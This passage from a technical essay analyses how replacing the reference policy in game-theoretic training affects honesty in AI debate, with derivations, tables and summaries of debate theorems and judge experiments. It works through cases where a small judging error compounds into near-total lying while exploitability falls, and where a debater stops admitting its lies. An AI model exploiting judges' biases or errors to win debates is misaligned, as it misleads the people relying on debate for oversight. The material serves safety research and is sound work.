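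CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best overall. Both routes performed about as well as plain CFR or better, using their current policies rather than averages over training. The trailing magnet sometimes converged much faster than the shrinking strength, even though it used the same settings in every game, while the shrinking schedules varied between games. Sokota and colleagues left proofs for both routes to future work.

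In the two-answer debate game, a direct calculation can take the place of a general proof. Lying always earns d more than honesty there, whatever the opponent does. Once the magnet follows the policy at a steady distance, the log-odds of lying change with each update by

s · d / (1 + sη/τ),

which is d/30 with the settings above. Suppose that d is 0.05 and that the first magnet lies 1% of the time. Lies then outnumber honest answers after about 2,700 updates. With no magnet at all, this would take about 920 updates, and a fixed magnet of the same strength would hold lying at 1.05% indefinitely. The trailing magnet therefore makes the loss of honesty three times slower but doesn't prevent it. If d is −0.05, the policy moves toward complete honesty at the same speed.

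### Replacement as a proximal point method

A two-loop scheme is slower but easier to analyze. The inner loop runs magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet until play settles, and the outer loop makes the solution the new magnet. According to *NashPG*, the outer loop is an instance of the proximal point method, a classical technique that replaces a hard problem with a series of problems, each made easier by a penalty for departing from the previous solution. As in regularized Nash dynamics, the penalty leaves no bias once the solutions stop changing.

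The main step in the convergence proof is an inequality. Let μₙ be the reference in round n and π* any Nash equilibrium of the original game, with each divergence summed over the two players. Then

KL(π* ‖ μₙ) ≥ KL(π* ‖ μₙ₊₁) + KL(μₙ₊₁ ‖ μₙ).

Each replacement brings the reference closer to the equilibrium, by at least the size of the move.

The proof is short for a game with a single move. The new reference is the old one reweighted by exp(r(a)/η), where r(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's new reference. Substituting this into the three divergences shows that the left side exceeds the right by G/η, where G is the sum of what each player would earn by using its equilibrium strategy against the other's new reference. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, and the two players' values sum to zero, so G can't be negative.

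Matching pennies gives a numerical check. In the previous section's run with extreme references, the first replacement reduced the divergence from 5.52 to 0.62. The drop of 4.90 equals the divergence of the new references from the old ones. The two sides are equal because playing heads half the time earns zero against every opponent, so G is zero.

Summing the inequality over all rounds shows that the moves total at most KL(π* ‖ μ₀), the equilibrium's divergence from the first reference, so they must shrink toward zero. To complete the proof, one must still show that the references converge to an equilibrium.

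### What the convergence theorems assume

*NashPG* completes the proof by assuming that the game has an interior equilibrium. The divergence of this equilibrium from the reference never grows, so no action's probability under the reference can fall to zero. The references therefore stay in the interior, where the argument holds, and converge to an equilibrium, even if the game has several. The theorem also assumes that every inner loop runs to completion.

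Requiring an interior equilibrium excludes the two-answer debate game, as in the 2020 theorem. The inequality doesn't need this restriction, since all three divergences are still finite when the equilibrium is pure and the references have full support.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem without the restriction. It treats language-model training as a game in which two models answer the same prompt and a preference model gives the probability that one answer is better. Choosing opening answers in a debate is also a symmetric zero-sum game. The theorem requires only that the first reference have full support. Each replacement reduces the divergence between the reference and the nearest equilibrium until the reference reaches one, and the sequence of references converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

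Such a game can have more than one equilibrium, although Wang and colleagues describe the equilibrium as unique. If two answers are equally good and beat all others, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Their theorem doesn't depend on uniqueness, because it measures the distance to the whole set of equilibria. Another theorem covers rounds that end with only an approximate solution. Their linear rate applies within each round, and the main theorem on replacement gives no rate. They report that the method significantly improved language models. In the language-model form of their update, the reference also supplies the opposing answers, so replacing it changes the opponent as well as the penalty.

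A different use of the proximal point idea leaves the first reference in place. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize a language model for departing from two policies at once. One is the original reference, with strength η, and the other is the previous round's solution, with a separate strength κ. The two penalties together are equivalent to a single penalty of strength η + κ toward a reference proportional to

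μ(a)^(η/(η+κ)) · πₙ(a)^(κ/(η+κ)).

In one set of experiments κ was ten times η, which gives the original reference a weight of only 1/11. That reference still determines the result, because once the solutions stop changing, the penalty for departing from the previous solution is zero and play is at the regularized equilibrium of the original reference with strength η. The method therefore uses the moving reference to stabilize training and the fixed one to preserve content. Because the penalty toward the fixed reference remains, play never reaches an exact equilibrium of the unregularized game.

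Tiapkin and colleagues also allow each round to be solved inexactly, with error ε. The divergence from the regularized equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η/(2κ) per round, down to a floor of 2ε/η². With κ ten times η, it halves about every 14 rounds. Halving η, the strength of the fixed penalty, makes the worst-case floor four times as high. When the reference changes completely, no fixed penalty remains to correct old mistakes, so errors can accumulate across rounds.

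| Theorem | Reference | Play converges to | Needs an interior equilibrium in the original game | Allows inexact rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokota and colleagues | Fixed | Regularized equilibrium | No | Has only one round |
| *NashPG* | Replaced after each round | Exact equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Replaced after each round | Exact equilibrium | No | Yes, in a separate theorem |
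| Tiapkin and colleagues | Fixed, with a second one that moves | Regularized equilibrium | No | Yes, with some remaining error |

Of these results, Tiapkin and colleagues' come closest to real training. They cover learning from sampled comparisons and some policies with adjustable parameters, under conditions that a large neural network may not meet. The practical NashPG algorithm has no guarantee, as its paper acknowledges. The algorithm stops each round after a set number of updates, penalizes each decision separately, and runs on games whose equilibria may all lack full support.

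### Why NashDreamer reports no proof

*NashDreamer* (2026) states that magnetic mirror descent has no known convergence results when training switches the magnet or gradually weakens the penalty. But the theorems from 2024 and 2025 do prove convergence with a changing magnet. The timing of the magnet's changes explains the disagreement.

In a one-loop scheme, such as the trailing magnet, the magnet changes while the policies are still moving toward the current regularized equilibrium, and the equilibrium moves with it. An update can bring a policy closer to the old equilibrium but farther from the new one, so the fixed-magnet theorem no longer guarantees progress. The statement in *NashDreamer* fits both this case and the shrinking penalty.

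In a two-loop scheme, the magnet stays fixed until play has settled. The fixed-magnet theorem covers each round and the proximal point argument covers the sequence of rounds, so the statement is too broad for this case.

*NashDreamer* contrasts this supposed gap with regularized Nash dynamics, which has a convergence proof. But that proof also assumes that each round is solved exactly, which DeepNash didn't do, so the two methods have about equally strong support in theory. Adaptively perturbed mirror descent, a related scheme that also updates its reference periodically, has a stronger result. *NashPG* lists its error as being of order log T/√T after T updates. However, the scheme has to evaluate every decision in the game at each update, which is impossible in a large game.

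### Does replacement help in practice?

In the largest comparison, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), regularized Nash dynamics did not outperform either magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform magnet or PPO. PPO has no magnet, but it normally includes a bonus for random play, which has the same effect as a penalty for departing from a uniform reference. The comparison covered more than 7,000 training runs with 350 combinations of settings, on five games that have millions of distinct decision situations but are small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly.

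Careful tuning seems to explain part of this. In the 2022 experiments of Sokota and colleagues, PPO with default settings trained for 10 million steps in Abrupt Dark Hex on a 3×3 board and still lost essentially every game to a trained opponent, for an approximate exploitability of 1.00. Magnetic mirror descent, with a strength that shrank during training, reached 0.20. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have missed good settings for PPO because these games need a larger bonus for random play than most tasks do.

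Their result is stronger evidence against DeepNash's learning step than against replacing the reference, because swapping that step for PPO helped so much in larger games.

*NashDreamer* compares the same two methods and gets mixed results. Magnetic mirror descent converged faster in small games. The two larger games are Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and Battleship on a 5×5 board. For these, the paper estimates exploitability by training opponents against the final policies and adding up what they win from each side, so the figures are lower bounds. The ranges cover two standard deviations across training runs.

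| Game and training data | Magnetic mirror descent, fixed magnet | Regularized Nash dynamics, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, real games only | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.29 |
| Goofspiel, with simulated games | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.14 |
| Battleship, real games only | 1.02 ± 0.15 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |
| Battleship, with simulated games | 0.82 ± 0.16 | 1.17 ± 0.26 |

The method with replacement did clearly better in Goofspiel and somewhat worse in Battleship. The methods also differ in how they apply the penalty and update the policy, so neither result isolates the effect of replacement.

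The experiments in *NashPG* come closer to isolating the effect of replacing the reference. The NashPG algorithm trains with PPO and a penalty toward a reference policy, and it replaces that reference every 10,000 updates, for 25 rounds in most games. The paper compares it with magnetic mirror descent using the same networks, the same total number of updates and η = 0.2. Replacing the reference usually led to lower exploitability. Varying the penalty's strength in Kuhn and Leduc poker showed why. A very strong penalty left magnetic mirror descent farther from equilibrium but only slowed the methods that replace their reference. A very weak penalty hurt all the methods because it did too little to stabilize noisy learning.

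The advantage was less consistent in direct matches in large games. The algorithm with replacement beat magnetic mirror descent by an average of 0.111 ± 0.023 in two-player Texas Hold'em, but its leads in Liar's Dice and Battleship were only 0.008 and 0.004, both within the variation between runs. Rudolph and colleagues say the likely reason is that success in a small game depends on learning nearly exact probabilities for a few familiar situations, whereas a large game mostly requires sensible play in situations that never came up in training. Replacement corrects the bias caused by the penalty, and that bias may be small compared with the other errors in a large game.

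Replacement might help language models more, since developers often use a reference far from uniform. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with and without a moving second reference. A larger Gemma model rated the answers from the version with the moving reference better in 56.3% of comparisons. The original reference stayed in place throughout, so the gain came from greater stability and not from discarding what the reference contained. The comparisons didn't test for honesty.

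Some of the strongest recent game-playing agents provide little evidence for replacing the reference policy. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that surpassed DeepNash's human-level play. *NashDreamer* lists this agent as an application of magnetic mirror descent, but that description does not establish whether its magnet moved. The agent also searches ahead during play, so its strength is little evidence for or against replacement.

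Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, is a clearer example. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They credit much of its performance to averaging the network's parameters over training, and they halved the computation per training iteration by learning only from the most informative samples. Neither technique replaces a reference. A developer who wants strong play in a large game may therefore not need to replace the first reference, even though the proofs of exact play depend on replacing it.

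## What survives of the reference when honest play is an equilibrium

Repeatedly replacing the reference removes the penalty's direct pull toward the first reference, but some of that reference can survive. If honest play by both players is a Nash equilibrium, the inequality behind the convergence proofs gives a lower bound on their honesty. How far their honesty stays above that bound depends on whether lies do worse than honest answers or equally well.

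### A floor under honesty

As the previous section showed, each replacement reduces the KL divergence of a Nash equilibrium from the references, summed over both players, by at least the size of the step. *NashPG* proves this for every Nash equilibrium, including pure ones. One player's own divergence can still rise while the sum falls.

Now suppose that it is an equilibrium for both players always to answer honestly. Let h and h′ be the probabilities of an honest answer under the two references. The divergence of "always honest" from a reference is then −log h, and the inequality becomes

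hₙ₊₁ · h′ₙ₊₁ ≥ hₙ · h′ₙ · exp( KL(μₙ₊₁ ‖ μₙ) + KL(μ′ₙ₊₁ ‖ μ′ₙ) ).

The product of the two probabilities never falls, and it rises whenever either reference changes. The papers prove the inequality for equilibria in general. The result about honesty is derived from it and is not a published theorem.

Since neither probability can exceed 1, each player's honesty also stays at or above the starting product. If both first references lie 1% of the time, the product starts at 0.9801, so neither player ever lies more than 1.99% of the time. The bound depends on both references, so if one player starts at 99% honesty and the other at 50%, it guarantees only 49.5% honesty for each.

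In symmetric self-play, one model plays both sides from the same reference, so h and h′ are equal and neither player's honesty can fall. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this for language models, in which the divergence of the equilibrium policy from the current policy never rises. The theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to the same answers as the starting model. "Always honest" fails this condition if the starting model sometimes lies, but the inequality holds without the condition. Liu and colleagues also point out that the result holds for any positive regularization strength η, so a developer can change η from round to round without losing the floor.

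### When lying costs something

In the two-answer debate game, lying against an honest opponent earns d. If d is negative, each replacement of the reference multiplies the odds of lying by exp(d/η). With d = −0.05 and η = 0.2, this factor is 0.78. The table shows the resulting rate of lying for three initial references.

| Replacements | Reference lies 1% | Reference lies 50% | Reference lies 90% |
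|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.78% | 44% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.29% | 22% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 7.6% | 42% |
| 20 | 0.007% | 0.67% | 5.7% |

If the reference were fixed, play would stay at the values in the row for one replacement. For the reference that lies 1% of the time, twenty replacements reduce lying from 0.78% in that row to about 0.007%. Replacing an honest reference therefore makes play more honest when lying lowers the player's payoff.

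Honesty also rises faster here than the floor requires. The first replacement reduces the summed divergence from the honest equilibrium by 0.0044. The step itself accounts for only 0.0005 of this, and the rest comes from the payoff each player loses by still lying occasionally.

All three columns head toward zero. The same happens in any one-shot zero-sum game in which every lie does strictly worse than honesty against an honest opponent, because honest play is then the only equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, so if there were a second equilibrium, some dishonest strategy would do as well as honesty against an honest opponent, which contradicts the assumption. By the theorem of Wang and colleagues, replacing the reference then leads to complete honesty from any first reference with full support.

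In this case, an honest reference mainly saves time. A reference that lies half the time needs 19 replacements to bring lying below 1%, where the honest reference starts. An honest reference also limits how much the model lies during training. A smaller payoff loss from lying slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. If d is −0.005, each replacement cuts the odds of lying by only 2.5%. Even so, a run with about 160 replacements, as many as DeepNash's, would reduce lying from 1% to 0.02%.

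In this game, n replacements at strength η give the same policy as one fixed reference at strength η/n, because the value of a lie doesn't depend on what the opponent does. When it does depend on the opponent, the two approaches can end with different policies.

### When lying and honesty tie

Some lies don't change the payoff, for example when the judge can't tell two answers apart and the opponent has no argument that separates them. If two actions earn the same against everything the opponent can do, each replacement multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. In the two-answer game with d = 0, the player therefore keeps the first reference's rate of lying through any number of replacements, whether that rate is 1% or 40%. The first reference matters most in this case, because it alone determines how often the player lies.

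Other actions have equal payoffs only at equilibrium. Suppose a debater either answers honestly or lies, and a critic replies with either an honest critique, A, or a misleading one, B. Against A, the debater gets 0 whether or not it lied. B backfires on the critic, especially when there was a lie to expose, so the debater gets 1 if it was honest and 2 if it lied. The critic loses whatever the debater wins.

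A is better for the critic whatever the debater does. At every equilibrium the critic therefore always chooses A, and the debater may then lie at any rate, since lying and honesty both earn 0. Let p be the probability that the debater lies and q the probability that the critic chooses B, with p₀ and q₀ the values under the references. Lying earns q more than honesty, while B costs the critic 1 + p on average. The penalized solution satisfies

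log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + q/η,

log( q / (1 − q) ) = log( q₀ / (1 − q₀) ) − (1 + p)/η.

Let η be 1, and let the first references lie 10% of the time and choose evenly between A and B. Repeated replacement gives these values:

| Replacements | Debater lies | Critic chooses A | Product of honest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 12.4% | 75.5% | 0.66 |
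| 2 | 13.5% | 90.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 13.9% | 96.8% | 0.83 |
| Limit | 14.1% | 100% | 0.86 |

The product rises in every round, as the inequality requires, but the debater's honesty falls from 90% to 86%. While the critic still sometimes chooses B, lying scores slightly better than honesty. Once the critic stops choosing B, lying loses this advantage, but nothing then reduces how often the debater lies. The final rate of lying therefore depends on what happened before the critic learned to play well.

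The shift can also go the other way. If an honest debater got 2 against B and a lying one got 1, lying would settle near 8.7%. The direction depends on which answer does better against an opponent that is still making mistakes. In debate, a weak critic may miss lies that a strong critic would expose, which would favor lying early in training.

A critic that starts closer to equilibrium reduces the shift. If the critic's first reference chooses A 99% of the time, the debater's lying rises only from 10% to 10.05%. A weaker penalty also reduces the shift. With η = 0.2 and the original references, lying ends at 10.2%, because the critic gives up B almost entirely in the first round. A very strong penalty makes the critic change slowly, so lying remains advantageous for many more rounds. As η grows, the final rate of lying approaches 17%. Under replacement, a stronger penalty can therefore move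 play further from the first reference.

The other route to exact play keeps the first reference and gradually weakens the penalty. In this game, the debater lies 12.4% of the time at η = 1 and 10.2% at η = 0.2, and the rate approaches 10% as η goes to zero. The probability that the critic chooses B goes to zero much faster than η does, so the lie's advantage divided by η also goes to zero.

This result follows from the same inequality. For a single round from the first reference, it implies

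KL(μ₁ ‖ μ₀) ≤ KL(π* ‖ μ₀), with each side summed over both players,

for every equilibrium π* and every strength η. As η shrinks, the solution μ₁ approaches an equilibrium of the original game, and no other equilibrium can have a smaller divergence from the first reference. Here, the equilibrium with 10% lying has a divergence of 0.693, compared with 0.701 for the one that replacement reaches. Replacement has no such property. It prevents the references from moving away from any equilibrium, but it doesn't select the one nearest the start.

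Both routes end in exact Nash play, so a developer who measured only exploitability could not distinguish a debater that lies 10% of the time from one that lies 14%.

### Why the theory often leaves ties out

Much of the theory assumes that there is only one equilibrium, so the question of which one training selects can't arise. The DeepNash paper by Perolat and colleagues makes this assumption "for simplicity" when explaining regularized Nash dynamics. Wang and colleagues make it too, but the uniqueness proof in their appendix relies on the KL penalty, so it applies only to the penalized game.

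*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) also assumes a unique equilibrium. It cites an argument that zero-sum games with several equilibria have measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never give more than one equilibrium. But the payoffs of a debate aren't random in this sense. Two answers may differ only in a detail that no judge could check. In a debate with several turns, two strategies may differ only in how they would respond to a question that nobody asks. The rules of the game give such strategies the same payoff, and small changes to the judge's scores wouldn't make their payoffs differ.

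The usual measure of progress, the divergence from the nearest equilibrium that Wang and colleagues use, can also miss a change in honesty. In the game with the critic, every rate of lying belongs to some equilibrium, so the debater contributes nothing to the divergence. The divergence starts at 0.693, all from the critic, and falls to zero while the debater's rate of lying rises from 10% to 14%.

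With many equilibria, play could also approach the set of equilibria without settling at one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that this can happen in fictitious play, an older method in which each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. The players' averages approach the set of equilibria in any zero-sum game. But if a player's equilibrium strategies all use every action and fill a region of positive size, that player's average can't settle at a single strategy when it starts outside the region.

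Replacement avoids this problem because the inequality holds for every equilibrium. If the references repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some equilibrium, their divergence from it gets arbitrarily close to zero. Because this divergence never rises, it then stays near zero, so the references converge to that equilibrium. An honest debater's rate of lying may shift during training, as in the game with the critic, but it converges if the replacements are exact.

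Real training solves each round only approximately. When two answers have identical payoffs, an error in one round changes the ratio of their probabilities, and later rounds don't tend to reverse the change. Suppose each round adds an independent random error of typical size 0.05 to the log-odds of lying. After 160 rounds, the errors add up to a typical size of 0.63, enough to move a lying rate of 1% to about 0.5% or 1.9%. With a fixed reference, the errors wouldn't build up like this. With replacement, they wouldn't matter much if lying lowered the payoff by 0.05 and η were 0.2, because each replacement would then lower the log-odds by 0.25.

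### Where the floor gives less protection

So far, each player has had only one honest answer, but a language model can state the same truth in many ways, some more persuasive than others. If every combination of honest answers is an equilibrium, the floor applies to the players' total probability of answering honestly. This is because each reference can be compared with an equilibrium strategy that uses the same honest answers in the same proportions but never lies. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the total honest probability.

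If only some honest answers belong to an equilibrium, the floor protects only those. Consider a symmetric game with three answers: a well-argued honest one, a badly argued honest one and a lie. The well-argued answer beats the other two by 1 point, and the lie beats the badly argued answer by 1 point. The only equilibrium is for both players to give the well-argued answer. Let η be 1, and let the reference give the well-argued answer 9% of the time, the badly argued one 90% of the time and the lie 1% of the time. This reference is 99% honest, but the floor guarantees only that the well-argued answer's probability stays at or above 9%.

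In this game, lying rises to 1.9% after the first replacement and 2.4% after the second, then falls to 1.9%, 1.0% and 0.4% after the next three. Lying increases at first because most honest answers are badly argued, and it declines as the well-argued answer spreads. Training ends in complete honesty, but a developer who stopped after two replacements would have a less honest model than the one they started with. A reference that is honest and also argues well would avoid much of this temporary increase in lying.

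The floor also becomes weaker in games with several moves. Perolat and colleagues (2020) prove a version of the inequality for such games, using the reward that divides the penalty by the opponent's reach probability. This version adds up the divergences at all the situations in which a player might have to choose, weighting each by the probability that the player's own equilibrium choices would lead there. The weights don't include the probabilities of the opponent's choices, so the sum includes situations that only a lie by the opponent would bring about.

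If the equilibrium is complete honesty, the floor now applies to the product of the probabilities of honest play across all situations that either player can reach without lying. With 99% honesty in each situation, this product is 0.37 for 100 situations and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Honesty in one situation could therefore fall a long way without lowering the product, provided it improved enough in others.

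Situations that a player reaches only after its own lie have zero weight in the sum, so the guarantee does not limit how the player's behavior changes there, even if the first reference was chosen partly because it corrects itself.

Suppose that an honest opening earns a debater 0. If it lies, the opponent always challenges the lie, and the debater can either admit it, which costs 1 point, or stand by it, which costs 0.2. The first reference lies 1% of the time and admits 90% of its lies. With η = 0.2, replacement has these effects:

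| Replacements | Opens with a lie | Admits the lie when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.043% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.014% | 0.3% |

The debater lies less and less, but it almost completely stops admitting its lies. The chance that it both lies and stands by the lie still falls, from 0.1% to 0.014%. By the standard of the game, losing the habit of admitting lies hardly matters, because the debater almost never has a lie to admit.

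The situation may be more common outside training. A user may give the model a transcript in which it has already made a false statement, or the model may say something it believes and then learn that it was wrong. Its response may depend on what it learned to do after a lie. After two replacements, only about one training debate in 7,000 would reach that situation, so evaluations that sample ordinary debates would be unlikely to reveal the change.

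## How repeated replacement compounds a judge's errors

When honest play is an equilibrium, replacing the reference can't reduce honesty below a certain level. But if the judge sometimes rewards a lie, honest play may be only close to an equilibrium. A small advantage for lying then causes only a small increase in lying if the reference stays fixed, but with replacement lying increases again in every round, so even a tiny advantage can end in almost complete dishonesty.

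### How much honesty one replacement can cost

The deviation gain, ε, is the most a player can gain by lying when the opponent plays honestly. Let ε′ be the opponent's deviation gain, and let h and h′ again be the probabilities of an honest answer under the two references. Each replacement then satisfies

log hₙ₊₁ + log h′ₙ₊₁ ≥ log hₙ + log h′ₙ − (ε + ε′)/η.

The summed log-probability of honesty can therefore fall by at most the two deviation gains divided by η. At an exact equilibrium both gains are zero, so the bound reduces to the floor in the previous section. This bound extends the published inequality but is not itself a published theorem.

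The derivation is short for a game with a single move. Let r(a) be the payoff of answer a against the opponent's new reference. The new reference is the old one reweighted by exp(r(a)/η), so for the honest answer

log hₙ₊₁ − log hₙ = r(honest)/η − log Z.

Averaging the same equation over the player's new reference gives the size of the step,

KL(μₙ₊₁ ‖ μₙ) = r̄/η − log Z,

where r̄ is the player's average payoff when both sides use their new references. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z:

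log hₙ₊₁ − log hₙ = KL(μₙ₊₁ ‖ μₙ) + [ r(honest) − r̄ ]/η.

Adding the corresponding equation for the opponent cancels the two average payoffs, because the game is zero-sum. The KL terms can't be negative, so the total change is at least [ r(honest) + r′(honest) ]/η. If both players were honest, their payoffs would sum to zero. The opponent can lower an honest player's payoff by at most ε′ by leaving honest play, and the player can lower an honest opponent's payoff by at most ε. The sum in the bracket is therefore at least −(ε + ε′), which proves the bound.

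Perolat and colleagues use the equilibrium condition in the same way for games with several moves, to show that no player gains by deviating. The same allowance therefore applies to their version of the inequality, although the whole loss could fall on a single situation.

When one model plays both sides from the same reference, n replacements leave its honesty at or above h₀ · exp(−nε/η).

### A small advantage over many rounds

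In the two-answer debate game, suppose lying against an honest opponent earns d = 0.05, η = 0.2, and the first reference lies 1% of the time. Each replacement multiplies the odds of lying by exp(0.25), or about 1.28.

| Replacements | Debater lies | Least honesty the bound allows | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 77% | 0.049 |
| 10 | 11% | 8% | 0.045 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.7% | 0.020 |
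| 40 | 99.5% | 0.005% | 0.0002 |

The bound is far too pessimistic in the early rounds, when there are few lies to multiply. But once most answers are lies, each replacement cuts the remaining share of honest answers by close to 22%, the most the bound allows per round, so no bound with a smaller loss per round could hold for every game.

Exploitability falls throughout the run. A developer who tracked only this number would see steady progress while the debater became a liar.

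In this game, K replacements at strength η have the same effect as one fixed reference at strength η/K. Twenty replacements at 0.2 match a fixed reference at 0.01, which is why the policy lies 60% of the time in both cases. About 160 replacements, as many as DeepNash used, match a fixed reference at 0.00125. The penalty in each round stays equally strong, but the first reference has less influence on the result with each replacement.

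Making the first reference more honest helps surprisingly little. If it lies 1% of the time, lies outnumber honest answers after 19 replacements. Cutting that rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only delays this to 37 replacements.

### How small the advantage would have to be

The bound also gives a tolerance, the largest deviation gain at which a training run is guaranteed to keep at least half of each player's honesty. When one model plays both sides, this requires Kε/η to be no more than log 2, so

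ε ≤ 0.693 · η/K.

The next table gives this tolerance for payoffs between −1 and 1 and η = 0.2. The last column gives the largest d that would keep half the honesty in the two-answer game when the starting reference lies 1% of the time.

| Replacements | Guaranteed in any such game | Two-answer game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.092 |
| 25 | 0.0055 | 0.037 |
| 160 | 0.00087 | 0.0058 |

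If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a deviation gain of 0.00087 means that a liar wins 50.04% of its debates against an honest opponent, compared with 50% for an honest debater. Detecting that difference would take about five million debates. Even the larger figure of 0.0058 corresponds to a win rate of only 50.3%.

If a run exceeds the tolerance, the theory no longer guarantees that the policy will stay honest, though it may. A developer could raise the tolerance by using a larger η or fewer replacements. But in the two-answer game, the same ratio K/η determines how much of the penalty's bias remains, so either change would also leave play further from the exact equilibrium.

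The tolerance also applies to each question separately if the model can tell them apart. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the lie won on 11.1% of images. A model that recognized these images could learn to lie only on them, and honesty's large average advantage would not prevent this.

### What the debate theorems prove

Theorems about debate show that lying can be a losing strategy under ideal conditions. The original theorem, by Irving and colleagues, covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. For any such problem, there is a fast judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

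For example, Alice states how many primes there are up to a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice always loses to a good opponent if her total is false, so the deviation gain is zero. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge gets the final check right. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any particular setting.

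In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computation. A feasible amount is enough, even against an opponent with no such limit. The honest debater always wins if human judgments are consistent. If they vary at random, the protocol gives the right verdict at least 60% of the time, provided that small changes in those judgments can't change the answer much.

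A 60% guarantee alone would be far too weak for repeated replacement. Suppose the debater defending the truth would win every time if both sides followed the protocol, but a dishonest opponent could reduce this to 60%. The opponent would gain 0.8 by being dishonest, about 900 times the tolerance for 160 replacements. By a standard bound on random errors, repeating the debate about 390 times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the gain to 0.00087, within the tolerance.

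Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a judge that gives wrong answers to some subset of questions.

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many difficult parts that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this by having an estimator assign a probability to each part. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a false argument, with little more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem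 caused by an earlier definition of stability.

This result concerns approximate equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and neither side can gain more than a small amount, α, by changing strategy. If every such equilibrium gives correct answers, training that approaches an exact equilibrium should end in correct answers. That would be a stronger protection than a low deviation gain. But the estimator may need more computation than the prover, and a single model playing both roles may not meet that condition.

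The 2023 and 2025 theorems both define a correct answer as one that human judgment would support after checking every step of the argument. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, the resulting answer still counts as correct under this definition. The theorems therefore show how debate can extend reliable judgment to harder questions, but they don't bound how much a debater can gain from a judge's systematic mistakes.

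*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning through debate is brittle when the judge's feedback is noisy or the model's assumptions are slightly wrong, and that small errors may reduce accuracy disproportionately. It also finds that debate can work less well when the debaters are opponents than when they cooperate.

### How often judges are wrong

Five experiments with 507 participants, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), give some idea of the size of these mistakes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing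 from a single advocate made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway human judges. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of these, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants identified the side that used a trick, and those who did were less likely to favor that side.

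If two honest debaters would each win half the time, a shift of 8.6 percentage points equals 0.17 on the scale from −1 to 1, about 200 times the tolerance for 160 replacements. With η = 0.2, a debater that at first used a trick with this effect 1% of the time would use it more than half the time after six replacements.

That calculation probably overstates the value of an outright lie. The debaters had instructions not to invent facts, and an honest debater could also use jargon or write at length. The researchers kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges. Still, the result shows that verdicts depend on more than the truth, and the gain would have to be hundreds of times smaller to meet the tolerance.

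The next table converts average accuracy into the average payoff of arguing for the false answer.

| Experiment | Judge | False side wins | Average payoff of the false side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Image classifier | 11% | −0.78 |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 10% | −0.81 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | −0.58 |
| Carro and colleagues | Humans | 42% | −0.15 |
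| Liu and colleagues, truth speaks first | Humans | 37% | −0.26 |
| Liu and colleagues, truth speaks second | Humans | 59% | 0.18 |

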